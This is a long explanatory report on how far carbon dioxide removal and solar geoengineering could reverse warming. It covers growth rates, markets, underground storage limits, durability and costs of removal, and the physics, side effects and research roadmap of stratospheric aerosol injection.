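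How much CO2 the rock has removed is hard to measure because the reaction takes anywhere from months to centuries, and some of the carbon can later escape from soil, groundwater or rivers. Companies combine field measurements with models, then subtract an allowance for losses. Net removal in registered projects ranges from 28% to 79% of the CO2 captured. Rates are usually higher in laboratories than in fields, so global estimates based on laboratory data may be too high.

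The official total for removal by enhanced weathering appears to have dropped from 30,000 tonnes in 2023 to 3,800 in 2025, mostly because the newer figure includes only removal that public documents can verify. Companies expanded their work during this time. Over 2024 and 2025, they spread about 50,000 tonnes of basalt in India and 48,000 in Brazil, and most of that rock has yet to react.

### Ocean methods

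The most developed ocean method adds alkaline material to seawater. This converts dissolved CO2 into bicarbonate, so the surface water can absorb more CO2 from the air. The material may be crushed minerals or a solution made with electricity, so the method requires mining, energy or both. Another method pumps seawater through electrochemical equipment that extracts its CO2 for storage underground. The treated water then absorbs more from the air. Because so much water must be processed, complete systems cost an estimated $1,000–2,000 a tonne, or $500–700 if they share equipment with a power station or desalination plant.

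Other proposals use living things. In parts of the ocean, especially around Antarctica, the water has plenty of other nutrients but little iron. Adding iron from ships would make plankton grow there, and some of the plankton would sink and carry carbon down. Nobody knows how much of that carbon would stay deep, so cost estimates range from under $10 to more than $10,000 a tonne. Growing seaweed and sinking it would probably cost more than $1,000 a tonne today. Both methods could also deprive marine life elsewhere of nutrients.

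In most ocean methods, CO2 enters the water gradually over a large area, and instruments cannot distinguish it from natural variation. Companies must therefore calculate removal with ocean models, which scientists have not yet validated for this purpose. A few systems avoid this problem by letting the CO2 react in a tank before releasing the water.

Checking that carbon has been removed adds an estimated 10–30% to the cost of most methods, though some estimates exceed 50%. The cheapest methods are often the hardest to verify or the easiest to undo, so a low price per tonne is only meaningful with good evidence that the carbon has left the air and will stay out.

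### How fast would novel removal have to grow?

In the most ambitious 1.5°C pathways that Edwards and colleagues examined, novel methods remove 70 million tonnes a year by 2030, 360 million by 2035 and 3.5 billion by 2050, which is about 1,700 times the 2.04 million tonnes removed in 2025. Edwards and colleagues estimate recent growth at 40% a year, and Smith and colleagues estimate 36% a year for 2020–2025. Growth slowed towards the end of that period. Removal was 1.4 million tonnes in 2023, so it grew about 21% a year from then to 2025, and would have grown nearly 30% a year if the Decatur plant had run throughout.

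The next table shows what would happen if either rate continued.

| Year | Needed in the 1.5°C pathways (million tonnes) | With 40% growth a year | With 21% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| 2035 | 360 | 59 | 13 |
| 2050 | 3,500 | 9,200 | 230 |

If novel methods grew by 40% a year for 25 years, they would remove too little carbon over the next ten years but more than enough by 2050. That is a big assumption, because growth rates usually fall as an industry gets larger. At 21% a year, novel methods would supply less than a tenth of what the pathways require in 2050.

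Edwards and colleagues also calculated what would happen if novel removal copied the early growth of three other technologies, starting from today's level:

- **Electric vehicles (sales from 2008).** Novel removal would reach 3.4 billion tonnes a year by 2037, well ahead of what the pathways need.
- **Solar power (capacity from 2004).** It would reach 1.1 billion tonnes by 2045, which is too slow.
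- **Synthetic ammonia (production from 1913).** It would reach 2.2 billion tonnes by 2050, about 60% of what the pathways need.

Removal would therefore have to grow faster than solar power did, though it could grow more slowly than electric vehicles did. The near-term targets are harder to meet. CDR2030, a UN-backed initiative, aims for 100 million tonnes of novel removal a year by 2030. Nemet and colleagues calculate that this would require growth of 86% a year from the 2023 level. Of the 181 technologies they compared, only lithium-ion battery storage and internet traffic grew faster than that. Starting from the 2025 level, the target would require growth of almost 120% a year.

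These comparisons show that such growth is possible, but they provide little evidence of whether it is likely. People bought solar panels for electricity and ammonia for fertiliser. A tonne of CO2 stored underground is of almost no use to its buyer, so demand depends on governments requiring removal or companies choosing to pay for it.

Construction has also fallen far behind companies' plans. Novel methods removed about 1 million tonnes in 2022, and company announcements implied more than 11 million by 2025. The actual figure was 2 million. Much of the shortfall came from one project, Summit Carbon Solutions' plan to collect CO2 from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota. Pipeline construction is suspended until 2028 because of local opposition.

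Plants now operating or under construction could remove about 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030. This estimate is more reliable than the earlier one because it leaves out most projects that have only been announced. But it assumes that new plants will reach full capacity, which Orca and Mammoth have not done. Even at full capacity, the plants would remove only 12% of the amount required in 2030 in the 1.5°C pathways.

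### The gap between pledges and 1.5°C pathways

Government plans also fall short. Edwards and colleagues added up the conventional and novel removal in countries' climate pledges and long-term strategies, then compared the total with the median of the most ambitious 1.5°C pathways.

| Year | Pledged (billion tonnes a year) | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 2035 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
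| 2050 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

The gap in 2050 is more than twice the total of today's removal. It is also a low estimate, because it is based on pathways in which countries start cutting emissions steeply at once. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a ten-year delay would add at least 150 billion tonnes to the amount that people need to remove. The calculation also assumes that countries will meet their pledges, although only about a third of countries mention novel removal in their mid-century strategies.

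Companies have announced ambitions for 5.3 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050, 71% of it from direct air capture. That is more than countries have pledged, but still about 3.5 billion tonnes a year less than the pathways need. Nemet and colleagues found that many of these ambitions are not tied to actual projects. Since the previous edition in 2024, ten companies have stopped reporting a long-term ambition, and five others have lowered or postponed theirs.

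### A market with one main buyer

Most novel removal depends on companies that voluntarily buy credits, each representing one tonne of CO2 removed. Microsoft accounted for 82% of the novel removal contracted in 2024 and 2025. NRDC's *The Carbon Removal Market Can Work* cites estimates that Microsoft makes up about 90% of voluntary demand.

Contracts are mostly promises of future removal. Buyers signed for 30.2 million tonnes of novel removal in 2025, nearly four times as much as in 2024, but suppliers received verified credits for only 1.25 million. Buyers other than Microsoft contracted about 7 million tonnes in 2024 and 2025 combined.

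In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft staff had said the company was pausing removal deals. By June, Edwards and colleagues were describing "recent adjustments to the pace of its procurement", which suggests a slowdown rather than a complete withdrawal. A pause would not in itself cancel existing contracts, so it would mainly affect plants that still need a buyer before they can raise money for construction. CDR.fyi (2026), a company that tracks the market, described it in June as still growing but becoming more selective.

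Demand from other sources is weak. Airlines can offset some of their emissions under an international scheme, and countries can trade credits under the Paris Agreement, but prices in both markets are too low to cover the cost of most novel methods. Clean Air Task Force's *It's not about Microsoft* (2026) argues that voluntary buying could never have supported an industry of several billion tonnes, and that companies and campaigners should put far more effort into public policy. The size of the 2050 gap supports this view. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland are considering letting polluters use novel removal to meet their legal obligations, which would create demand that does not depend on voluntary buying.

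The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Congress provided $3.5 billion for four large direct air capture hubs. If fully paid out, the hub funding would make up 44% of the world's public funding for removal demonstration projects. The government awarded $1.2 billion to two of the hubs in 2023, but by April 2026 it had not awarded the rest, and the future of all four was uncertain. The Department of Energy had also cancelled more than $3 billion in grants for clean energy and carbon management, and some recipients had sued.

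Other governments have replaced some of this support. Sweden plans to spend about $3.6 billion on BECCS between 2026 and 2046, including up to $2 billion for a plant in Stockholm that is due to start storing CO2 in 2028. Investment in removal companies recovered to $1.6 billion in 2025, close to its 2022 peak, although four companies received 72% of it. Losing one buyer, one government programme or a handful of companies could still set the industry back by years.

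### Will costs fall with experience?

Supporters of novel removal expect it to follow solar panels, which became much cheaper as factories made more of them. Economists describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time total production or capacity doubles. After *n* doublings, a product that began at cost *C* and has a learning rate *r* costs

*C* × (1 − *r*)^*n*

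Expanding direct air capture from 1,000 tonnes a year to a billion would mean doubling capacity about 20 times. If the cost started at $1,000 a tonne and fell by 10% with each doubling, it would end at about $120, but if it fell by only 5% each time, it would end at about $360. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this learning rate, which nobody can measure well yet because so few plants exist.

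The cost of direct air capture should fall somewhat. The first plant of its kind is expensive because engineers have little experience and have not yet optimised the design, and later plants can avoid its mistakes. A review that Fuss and colleagues cite concludes that the cost could fall from $400–2,500 a tonne to $100–600 at a scale of a billion tonnes a year. The IPCC had earlier given a range of $100–300, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *IPCC Working Group III report The land sector and climate mitigation* (2022). The upper estimate for a mature industry has doubled, so experience has not yet made researchers more optimistic.

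Average contract prices rose between 2024 and 2025 for seven of the ten novel methods that Johnstone and colleagues tracked, fell for two and did not change for one. The price of direct air capture rose from $315 to $593 a tonne, and that of BECCS from $245 to $364. These prices are weak evidence about costs, because few contracts disclose a price, the mix of projects changes from year to year, and subsidies can keep a price below the true cost. They do show that buyers have yet to benefit from any savings.

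Learning will probably also help some methods more than others. It should help direct air capture most, since equipment makes up much of the cost, though every plant will still need a lot of energy. BECCS needs crops, wood or waste, and some experts expect competition for these to raise its costs even as the equipment gets cheaper. Forestry already uses mature techniques, and its costs will probably rise as the cheapest land runs out.

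The cost of direct air capture could plausibly fall substantially if companies build many more plants. A price near $100 a tonne is possible, but too optimistic to plan around. Companies need buyers while costs are still high, but most buyers are waiting for lower prices. Governments solved the same problem for solar power by paying high prices for early panels, but few are doing this yet for carbon removal.

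## What limits the total that can ever be removed?

Removed carbon has to be stored permanently. Underground storage that meets cautious safety rules could hold enough CO2 to undo about 0.7°C of warming, and looser rules might double that. Over the next century, though, money, energy and the pace of construction will probably limit removal more than storage space does.

### How much CO2 fits underground

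Direct air capture and bioenergy plants mostly rely on sedimentary basins to store CO2. In these basins, layers of sand and mud have hardened into porous rock. The same basins hold most of the world's oil and gas. Estimates of their capacity have grown from at least 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 in a 2005 IPCC report to 10,000–40,000 billion today, according to Carbon Brief's *How the role of carbon storage has been hugely overestimated* (2025).

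Gidden, Joshi, Armitage and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this space people could use without serious risks. They started with 11,780 billion tonnes of storage, assuming that every 1,000 cubic kilometres of suitable rock can hold 37 million tonnes of CO2. That storage rate is cautious because it allows for the pressure that builds up as CO2 enters the rock. They then excluded unsuitable areas in stages.

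| What they excluded | Main reason | Storage lost (billion tonnes, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected areas | Conservation | 1,200 |
| Seabed outside undisputed national zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast | Unclear legal rights | 600 |
| Areas inside the polar circles | Fragile ecosystems, difficult access | 1,400 |
| Areas with moderate or high earthquake hazard | Faults could slip and let CO2 escape | 700 |
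| Land and seabed within 25 km of cities, as projected for 2100 | Safety and clean groundwater | 700 |
| Seabed under more than 300 metres of water | Cost, and accidents that are harder to control | 2,300 |
| Rock less than 1 km or more than 2.5 km deep | CO2 takes up more room near the surface, and deep injection may cause earthquakes | 3,400 |
| Other disputed areas, and land within 11 km of a border | Risk of conflict between countries | about 100 or less |

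This leaves a "prudent" limit of 1,460 billion tonnes, about 1,010 billion of it under land and 450 billion under the sea. Stricter or looser versions of the rules give limits from 1,290 to 2,710 billion tonnes. The loss attributed to each rule depends on the order in which the rules are applied, because an area that fails several is counted only under the first.

Filling the prudent storage limit of 1,460 billion tonnes with CO2 from the air would cool the planet by 0.66°C, assuming 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Gidden and colleagues round this to 0.7°C. Across the range of storage estimates, the cooling would be 0.6–1.2°C. If the climate responds more weakly, at 0.27°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the central figure falls to 0.4°C, though there would also be less warming to undo. The prudent limit is a little over half of the CO2 people had emitted by the early 2020s.

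A power station or cement works that captures fossil CO2 uses the same storage space without cooling the planet. If industry stored 5 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 a year for a century, it would fill 500 billion tonnes of storage that could otherwise have held enough CO2 removed from the air to cool the planet by more than 0.2°C.

In *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026), eight modelling teams simulated ways of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. If ambitious action starts at once, the median scenario stores 376 billion tonnes underground by 2100 and injects 7.5 billion tonnes a year by then. Continuing at that rate would fill the prudent storage space around 2245. If action is delayed by ten years, the median scenario stores 603 billion tonnes by 2100 and injects 15.1 billion a year by then, which would fill the space before 2160.

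The storage is also spread unevenly. Russia, the United States, Canada, Australia and Saudi Arabia have a lot of it, while Europe has much less. In many scenarios, Asia exceeds its prudent limit this century and would have to send CO2 elsewhere by ship or pipeline.

### Which limits could a later society change?

Physics largely sets the minimum depth for storing CO2. Below about 800 metres, pressure turns CO2 into a dense fluid that takes up roughly a thirtieth of its volume at the surface, so shallower rock holds far less. Earthquake hazard also depends on the location, although people decide how much risk to accept.

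Most of the other limits reflect law, cost or caution. The researchers set the water depth limit at 300 metres because more than 90% of today's offshore oil and gas installations are in shallower seas. Global CCS Institute's *Response to Gidden et al*, a letter from a think tank that promotes carbon capture, cites projects that operate outside these limits. Brazil has injected CO2 beneath 2,000 metres of water for a decade, and Norway's Northern Lights project stores it 2,600 metres underground. Carbfix in Iceland operates 8 km from populated areas, and Shell's Quest project in Canada operates 15 km from them. These cases show that well-chosen sites can work outside the limits, but they are weak evidence that the thousands of sites needed for large-scale reversal could do the same.

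If a later society kept only the rules on earthquakes and rock depth, about 3,000 billion tonnes of storage would be available, enough to undo about 1.4°C. This rough estimate assumes that those rules would exclude the same share of the reopened areas as they did elsewhere. Relaxing the maximum depth would add more storage, since some studies consider depths down to 4 km.

Seven professors at Imperial College London think the estimate is too low for a different reason. In the college's *Energy Transition Commentary*, they argue that geological surveys already account for most of the physical limits and use much more detailed data. They also object that the study did not check its method against regional surveys in Britain, Norway and the United States. This criticism is serious because an error in the assumed capacity of the rock would affect every figure in the study.

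The professors add that even the low estimate would provide 125–270 years of storage at 10 billion tonnes a year, which they consider more than enough for carbon capture to help the world reach net zero. They are probably right about net zero, but undoing a full degree of warming would take about 2,200 billion tonnes of storage, well above the central prudent limit.

Both replies identify the speed of construction as the tighter limit for the coming decades. Gidden and colleagues did not include limits on how fast wells can inject CO2, and including them would probably lower their estimate. They describe the total as an assessment of today's reserves, which could change with knowledge, public preferences and regulation. It is therefore better to treat 1,460 billion tonnes as a planning limit than as a fixed physical limit.

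### Basalt and other places to put carbon

Basalt, a common volcanic rock, could add a lot of storage. CO2 dissolved in water reacts with calcium, magnesium and iron in the rock to form solid carbonate minerals, which are much less likely to leak than a fluid. Carbfix's *Where does it work?* puts the theoretical capacity at at least 4,000 billion tonnes in Europe and 7,500 billion in the United States. If people could use a tenth of that, the prudent limit would rise by almost 80%.

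Carbfix sells this technology, and its estimate doesn't account for whether enough water is available or whether fluid can flow through the rock. Worldwide, projects have injected only about 100,000 tonnes of CO2 into basalt and similar rocks, according to IEAGHG's *Review of CO2 storage via in-situ mineralisation in mafic-ultramafic rocks* (2025). Estimates of total capacity range from billions to trillions of tonnes because researchers use different methods.

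Water could be the main obstacle to storing CO2 in basalt. A planned terminal in Iceland would need about 3,000 litres of water a second to store 3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or more than 30 tonnes for each tonne of CO2. Storing a billion tonnes a year this way would take about 1,000 cubic metres a second, the flow of a large river. Operators can instead inject CO2 as a dense fluid without adding water, but they have less experience doing this in basalt. IEAGHG found no earthquakes caused by CO2 injection at existing sites, though larger projects could raise the risk.

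Biochar, enhanced weathering and adding alkalinity to seawater don't use underground storage, so the 0.7°C limit does not apply to them. In the delayed scenarios of *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, bioenergy with carbon capture and direct air capture supply about half of all removal in 2100. Enhanced weathering and ocean methods typically supply less than a fifth. These methods could eventually become more important than underground storage, but they would have to grow enormously.

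### How long does the carbon stay stored?

*Considering durability in carbon dioxide removal strategies for climate change mitigation*, by Streck, Minoli and colleagues, describes durability in terms of how long carbon stays stored and the risk that something releases it. That risk is high for forests, where fire, drought, pests or logging by a new owner can return decades of stored carbon to the air. Ploughing can also release carbon stored in soil. Argus Media reported that UNEP expects climate change to reduce both the uptake and the retention of carbon by some natural methods.

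A forest can store carbon for much longer than any of its trees live if people let it regrow after each loss and the climate still suits it. But mature forests absorb little additional carbon, and suitable land runs out. In the median scenario with immediate action, conventional removal grows only from 5.6 billion tonnes a year in 2050 to 6 billion in 2100.

Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and two colleagues at ETH Zurich simulated what happens over 500 years if stored carbon escapes (Hausfather, 2024, *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for stabilizing temperatures*). In each simulation, they emitted a billion tonnes of CO2 and removed the same amount at the same time. The removed CO2 then stayed in storage for an average of 100 years, an average of 1,000 years, or for ever. Only permanent storage fully cancelled the warming over the 500 years.

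The storage loses a fixed share of its carbon each year, so the amount left after *t* years is

share still stored = e^(−*t*/average storage time)

If carbon stays in storage for an average of 100 years, 37% remains after one century and less than 1% after five. With an average of 1,000 years, 61% remains after five centuries.

The second experiment used a scenario in which warming levels off at about 1.8°C. People keep emitting 6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and remove the same amount, so the world appears to be at net zero. If the removed carbon stays in storage for an average of only 100 years, warming increases by a further 0.8°C, to about 2.6°C by 2500.

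A simple calculation gives warming close to the simulated figure. People add 6 billion tonnes of carbon to storage each year. The stored total can never exceed 600 billion tonnes, because at that size 6 billion tonnes also escape each year. Over 440 years, people would remove about 2,600 billion tonnes, and about 2,000 billion would return to the air. At the usual warming per tonne, the returned carbon would cause roughly 0.9°C of warming.

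Hausfather still sees a use for temporary storage, which can lower peak temperatures and offset emissions from cleared forests. He, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers*, examine another use, offsetting pollutants that warm the climate only temporarily. They warn that climate policies contradict the physics if they treat temporary and permanent removal as equivalent.

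Carbon dioxide stored underground can escape too, especially where old oil and gas wells pass through the rock above it and their cement has cracked. If people filled all the storage space considered prudent to use and 0.1% of the gas leaked each year, about 1.5 billion tonnes would escape in a year. People would have to remove that amount again just to keep the temperature steady.

### What would it cost?

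The next table gives the total cost of net removal at three constant prices. The brackets show the yearly cost over a century as a share of present world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Cooling | Net removal | At $100 a tonne | At $200 a tonne | At $600 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 220 billion tonnes | $22 trillion (0.2%) | $44 trillion (0.4%) | $132 trillion (1.1%) |
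| 0.5°C | 1,100 billion tonnes | $110 trillion (0.9%) | $220 trillion (1.8%) | $660 trillion (5.5%) |

The highest price is close to what buyers paid for direct air capture in 2025, and the lowest is an optimistic price for a mature industry. If world output grew by 1% a year, the average share of output spent over the century would be about 40% lower. A rich, growing world could therefore afford to undo 0.5°C of warming at $200 a tonne, but at $600 the cost would be comparable to major areas of public spending.

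The table covers only net removal, so offsetting the remaining emissions would require additional removal, as Geden and Reisinger point out in *Overshoot* (2025). In the median scenario with immediate action, offsetting them takes 10.9 billion tonnes of removal a year when the world reaches net zero. Cooling the planet by 0.5°C in a century takes another 11 billion tonnes a year of net removal, so if residual emissions stayed at the same level, the total removal needed would roughly double.

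Removing 5–22 billion tonnes a year would cost $1.3–6 trillion annually, or 1–6% of world output, according to an analysis reported in Carbon Pulse's *Net zero by 2050 requires 5-22 bln tonnes of removals annually* (2025). That is about $270 a tonne, between the middle and highest prices in the table. Dodds and colleagues estimate that on a pathway with very high overshoot, removal could make up 20–40% of all energy-system costs from 2050, a share they consider probably unsustainable.

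Carbon removal also becomes harder to fund once emissions fall. A carbon tax raises money while people pollute, but a world with net-negative emissions has to pay to remove more tonnes than it can tax. Geden and Reisinger expect carbon pricing to turn from a source of income into a significant financial burden.

### How much energy would it take?

An efficient direct air capture plant might need about 2 megawatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne of CO2. Undoing 0.1°C of warming over a century would then take about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 4% of the energy that consumers use worldwide. Undoing 0.5°C would take about 18%. Most of this energy could be heat, which is easier to supply than electricity in places with geothermal or waste heat.

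The State of CDR assessment gives a much higher figure, with each billion tonnes removed a year adding 5–6% to world energy demand. That implies about 12% more demand to reverse 0.1°C of warming and 60% more to reverse 0.5°C. The estimates differ so much because they depend on plant efficiency and on how analysts count the energy. On the higher estimate, direct air capture could not provide most of the removal without an enormous expansion of clean power.

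Scenarios reduce the burden by using several methods. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* estimates that, in scenarios with delayed action, all carbon capture and removal together use a median of 5.4% of final energy in 2100, and as much as 17% in one model. For comparison, data centres now use 0.36%.

### How much warming could removal undo?

In the scenarios that return to 1.5°C, the temperature falls by 0.22–0.46°C between its peak and 2100, partly because of cuts in methane. By the end of the century, net removal reaches roughly 6 billion tonnes a year if action is immediate and 15 billion if it is delayed. Over a century, the lower rate would cool the planet by about 0.25°C and the higher rate by about 0.7°C. A century at the higher rate would use about as much storage as the prudent limit allows, unless forests, rock weathering or the ocean held some of the carbon.

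A century of determined removal could therefore plausibly cool the planet by 0.2–0.5°C, assuming countries first cut emissions almost to zero. Even the lower end would require an industry far larger than today's.

Over several centuries, storage space matters more than the pace of construction. At a net 10 billion tonnes a year, people would fill the prudent storage space in about 150 years and undo 0.7°C of warming. Continuing for another 150 years would undo about 1.4°C in total, but only if people accepted storage in places that the prudent limit excludes or made storage in basalt work at scale. Current policies lead to 2.8°C by 2100, and if warming stopped there, this would be just enough to return to 1.5°C. Undoing much more than 1.5°C of warming would depend on methods that nobody has yet shown to work at close to the necessary scale.

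## What can solar geoengineering do, and how ready is it?

Solar geoengineering could probably cool the planet within a few years, at a small fraction of the cost of carbon removal. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft would release sulphur about 20 km above the ground. No existing aircraft can carry a heavy load that high, so nobody can do SAI at scale today. Scientists also cannot yet reliably predict how it would change rainfall in a particular region.

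### How sulphur cools the planet

The stratosphere is the layer of air above the weather. It begins about 17 km up in the tropics and much lower near the poles. Rain washes sulphur out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so sulphur droplets there can last more than a year.

In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulphur dioxide (SO2), a gas that reacts over several weeks to form sulphuric acid. The acid forms tiny new droplets or condenses onto existing ones, and the droplets collide and merge. They scatter some sunlight back to space. Large droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner, so the cooling from each tonne of sulphur depends heavily on droplet size. The droplets spread across a whole hemisphere over several months and begin to fall out as they grow, according to *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment*, part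 of a research plan by Reflective, a non-profit that funds work on SAI.

Air in the tropical stratosphere rises and drifts towards the poles, so droplets released in the tropics of both hemispheres can cover the whole planet. Nearer the poles, the air sinks and carries the droplets into the lower atmosphere, where rain and snow remove them, so people would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling.

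### What the Pinatubo eruption showed

Volcanoes provide the best evidence that this works. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 10 million tonnes of SO2 into the stratosphere. Alistair Duffey of University College London says in ASME's *Geoengineering Solution Embraces Aircraft to Cool Earth Temps* that the planet cooled by perhaps half a degree for a few years.

The eruption is weaker evidence about how much sulphur a cooling programme would need. A volcano releases one large cloud, while aircraft would leave narrow trails in which droplets might grow differently. Reflective notes that neither laboratories nor eruptions reproduce these conditions, and that climate models still do not reliably match observations of eruptions such as Pinatubo. The cooling was also too brief to show how ice sheets or the deep ocean would respond to decades of reduced sunlight.

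### The yearly dose and cost of 1°C of cooling

Duffey and colleagues ran 41 short simulations in the UK Earth System Model, varying the height, latitude and season of the injections. They found that injecting SO2 at 13 km and 60° north and south had 35% of the effect per tonne of injecting it at 20 km, as they report in *Low altitude high latitude stratospheric aerosol injection* (2025). At the lower height, 12 million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about 0.6°C, according to Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds*. These figures give a rough dose for 1°C:

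- **At 13 km:** 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 million tonnes of SO2 a year
- **At 20 km:** 20 × 0.35 = 7 million tonnes of SO2 a year

The calculation assumes that doubling the dose doubles the cooling. In practice, larger doses tend to produce larger droplets, so each extra tonne cools less.

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) gives a range of 1–10 million tonnes of sulphur a year for 1°C of cooling. Sulphur makes up half the weight of SO2, so this is 2–20 million tonnes of SO2. The estimate of 7 million tonnes falls within this range, but the true figure could be several times lower or higher.

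Seven million tonnes a year could cool the planet by 1°C, twice as much as Pinatubo's 10 million did, because a haze maintained for decades would give the ocean time to cool. Pinatubo's droplets had mostly fallen out within about two years, before the ocean had cooled much, and the ocean's warmth limited the cooling at the surface.

Horton and colleagues put the direct cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. At $50 billion, that would be about 0.04% of world output. Undoing 1°C of warming through carbon removal would mean removing about 2,200 billion tonnes of CO2. At $200 a tonne, that would cost $4.4 trillion a year for a century, almost 90 times as much. This comparison understates the relative cost of SAI, because spending on removal ends when the CO2 is gone, while spending on reflecting sunlight continues for as long as CO2 levels stay high. The direct cost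 also excludes any compensation for people the programme harms.

Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs* reports a much lower figure, still in circulation, averaging $2–2.5 billion a year over the first 15 years. This 2018 estimate is for a programme that starts small and only halves the growth in the heating effect of greenhouse gases, not for one that cools the planet by 1°C.

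### What it would leave unchanged or make worse

SAI would not stop ocean acidification, because the CO2 would stay in the air. Corals might avoid a marine heatwave and still have difficulty building their skeletons.

Rainfall would change too. Sunlight provides much of the energy that evaporates water, so dimming it reduces evaporation and therefore rain. Using SAI to cancel all the warming from CO2 would probably leave the world with slightly less rain than before the warming began. The regional effects are much harder to predict. The introduction to *Planetary Power* (Lazard 2026), a Carnegie Endowment collection, notes that models disagree in some regions even about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Better models could settle part of this disagreement, but the weather would still vary naturally. So if the monsoon failed three years into a programme, nobody could say with confidence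 whether the programme had caused it.

The effects of SAI should be compared with those of a hot world without it, where rainfall would also have changed. In idealised simulations by Peter Irvine and colleagues (2019), halving warming with solar geoengineering reduced key climate hazards. The average benefit could be large even if some places were worse off.

To make local effects easier to study, CarbonPlan, an American non-profit, has released finer-scale results from two climate models, described in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026). The grid cells are about 28 km across instead of about 110 km, which is small enough to show coastlines and mountains that matter for crops and water supply. The finer grid does not correct errors in the underlying models, so if two models project different rainfall for India, their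 finer-scale results will still differ.

Sulphuric acid droplets could also damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorine left over from old refrigerants and other chemicals reacts on the droplets' surfaces and becomes more destructive to ozone. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because few climate models can simulate it. A study for ESA lists this gap among the research needs.

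The sulphur eventually returns to the ground, some of it as acid rain. Injecting at 13 km would make this worse because the same cooling takes nearly three times as much sulphur as at 20 km.

### Greenland and Antarctica would respond differently

Greenland loses much of its ice through surface melting, which depends on air temperature and sunlight, and SAI would reduce both. Reflective's *Ice Sheets and Glaciers* cites a 2019 study in which Greenland lost 15–20% less ice than it would have without SAI, and a 2023 study that found a reduction of 31–38%. If Greenland lost ice 20% more slowly, its ice sheet would take 25% longer to shrink to the volume below which it would not regrow.

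Most of Antarctica is too cold for much surface melting, so cooler air would prevent little ice loss there. Cooler air would also carry less moisture, so less snow would fall to replace the ice that flows into the sea. Reflective thinks this loss of snowfall would probably outweigh the reduced melting, in which case SAI would harm the ice sheet's surface balance.

SAI would do less about the warm water that melts the West Antarctic ice shelves from below. How much heat reaches the ice depends on winds and currents as well as temperature. SAI could alter those currents in ways that increase or reduce melting, depending on where people injected the sulphur. A retreat already under way might continue even with SAI.

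Cooling the planet with SAI would very likely slow sea level rise but would not return the seas to their earlier level. Reflective leaves open the possibility that, after 0.5°C of cooling, land ice's contribution to sea level would be closer to what it would have been without SAI than to what it was when the planet was last at that temperature.

### Brighter clouds and slower glaciers

Marine cloud brightening would make clouds reflect more sunlight. Ships or platforms would spray tiny droplets of seawater upwards, and the salt left as they dried would whiten clouds by helping them form more and smaller droplets. The salt falls out within days, so the cooling would be mostly regional and the spraying would have to be almost continuous. *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* (Horton, 2024) describes the method as less studied than SAI.

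Australian researchers have tried brightening clouds around the Great Barrier Reef, hoping to protect corals from heat. A study using three climate models found that brightening Arctic clouds could help preserve sea ice and sustain the Atlantic overturning circulation, according to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates. A local project that cools one region strongly can shift winds and rain elsewhere.

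Ice-sheet engineering would act on the ice directly. Many glaciers slide on a film of water, and freezing that water could slow them by making the ice grip the rock. SAI largely fails to address this sliding, but work on refreezing is at an early stage. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that the Arête Glacier Initiative raised $5 million to improve sea-level forecasts and explore refreezing. Another group, the Arctic Ice Project, hoped to spread reflective glass beads on sea ice but ended its research amid concerns about the environment and deployment.

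### How much research remains?

Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides the work on sulphur-based SAI into four phases, with a decision about whether to continue before each new one.

| Phase | Main question | Duration | Cost | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Existing evidence | What do we know, and what is missing? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
| 1. Small outdoor experiments | Do droplets form and grow as models predict? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
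| 2. Large outdoor experiment | Do they spread around the globe as models predict? | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | About 66% |
| 3. Monitored cooling | Do the effects match predictions? | Ongoing | No estimate | No estimate |

If the first three phases ran one after another, they would take 10–22 years and cost $370 million to $1.4 billion. A programme that began in 2027 would finish them between 2037 and 2049. In UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, warming peaks around the middle of the century, so on the slower schedule the results would arrive only around the peak.

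The percentages refer only to cooling efficacy, roughly how much cooling a given amount of sulphur would produce. Even a successful second phase would leave large questions about rainfall and ice. Reflective judges that only long-term, sustained deployment could resolve the uncertainty about ice sheets, so anyone who decided to begin would have to do so before it was resolved.

In phase 1, an aircraft would release about 10 tonnes of SO2 at a time, less than 2% of what world aviation emits in a day. Another aircraft and balloons would then follow the plume for two to four weeks. The main purpose is to learn how droplets grow. Scientists are uncertain by a factor of 10,000 about how fast new particles form, but this uncertainty changes the number of particles large enough to affect the climate by only a factor of two, because most of the tiny particles merge. Small errors in the merging rate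 can have just as large an effect.

The phase 2 experiment would release about 25,000 tonnes of SO2 in one hemisphere, at 250 tonnes a day for roughly 100 days. That is about 1/280 of the yearly dose needed for 1°C of cooling when SO2 is injected at 20 km. The Ruang volcano in Indonesia released about 300,000 tonnes in 2024 without measurably changing the climate. But at this stage, studying SAI would be hard to distinguish from preparing to use it. The aircraft and ground equipment would be close to what deployment needs, and Reflective acknowledges that a decision to proceed would probably mean governments were seriously considering deployment.

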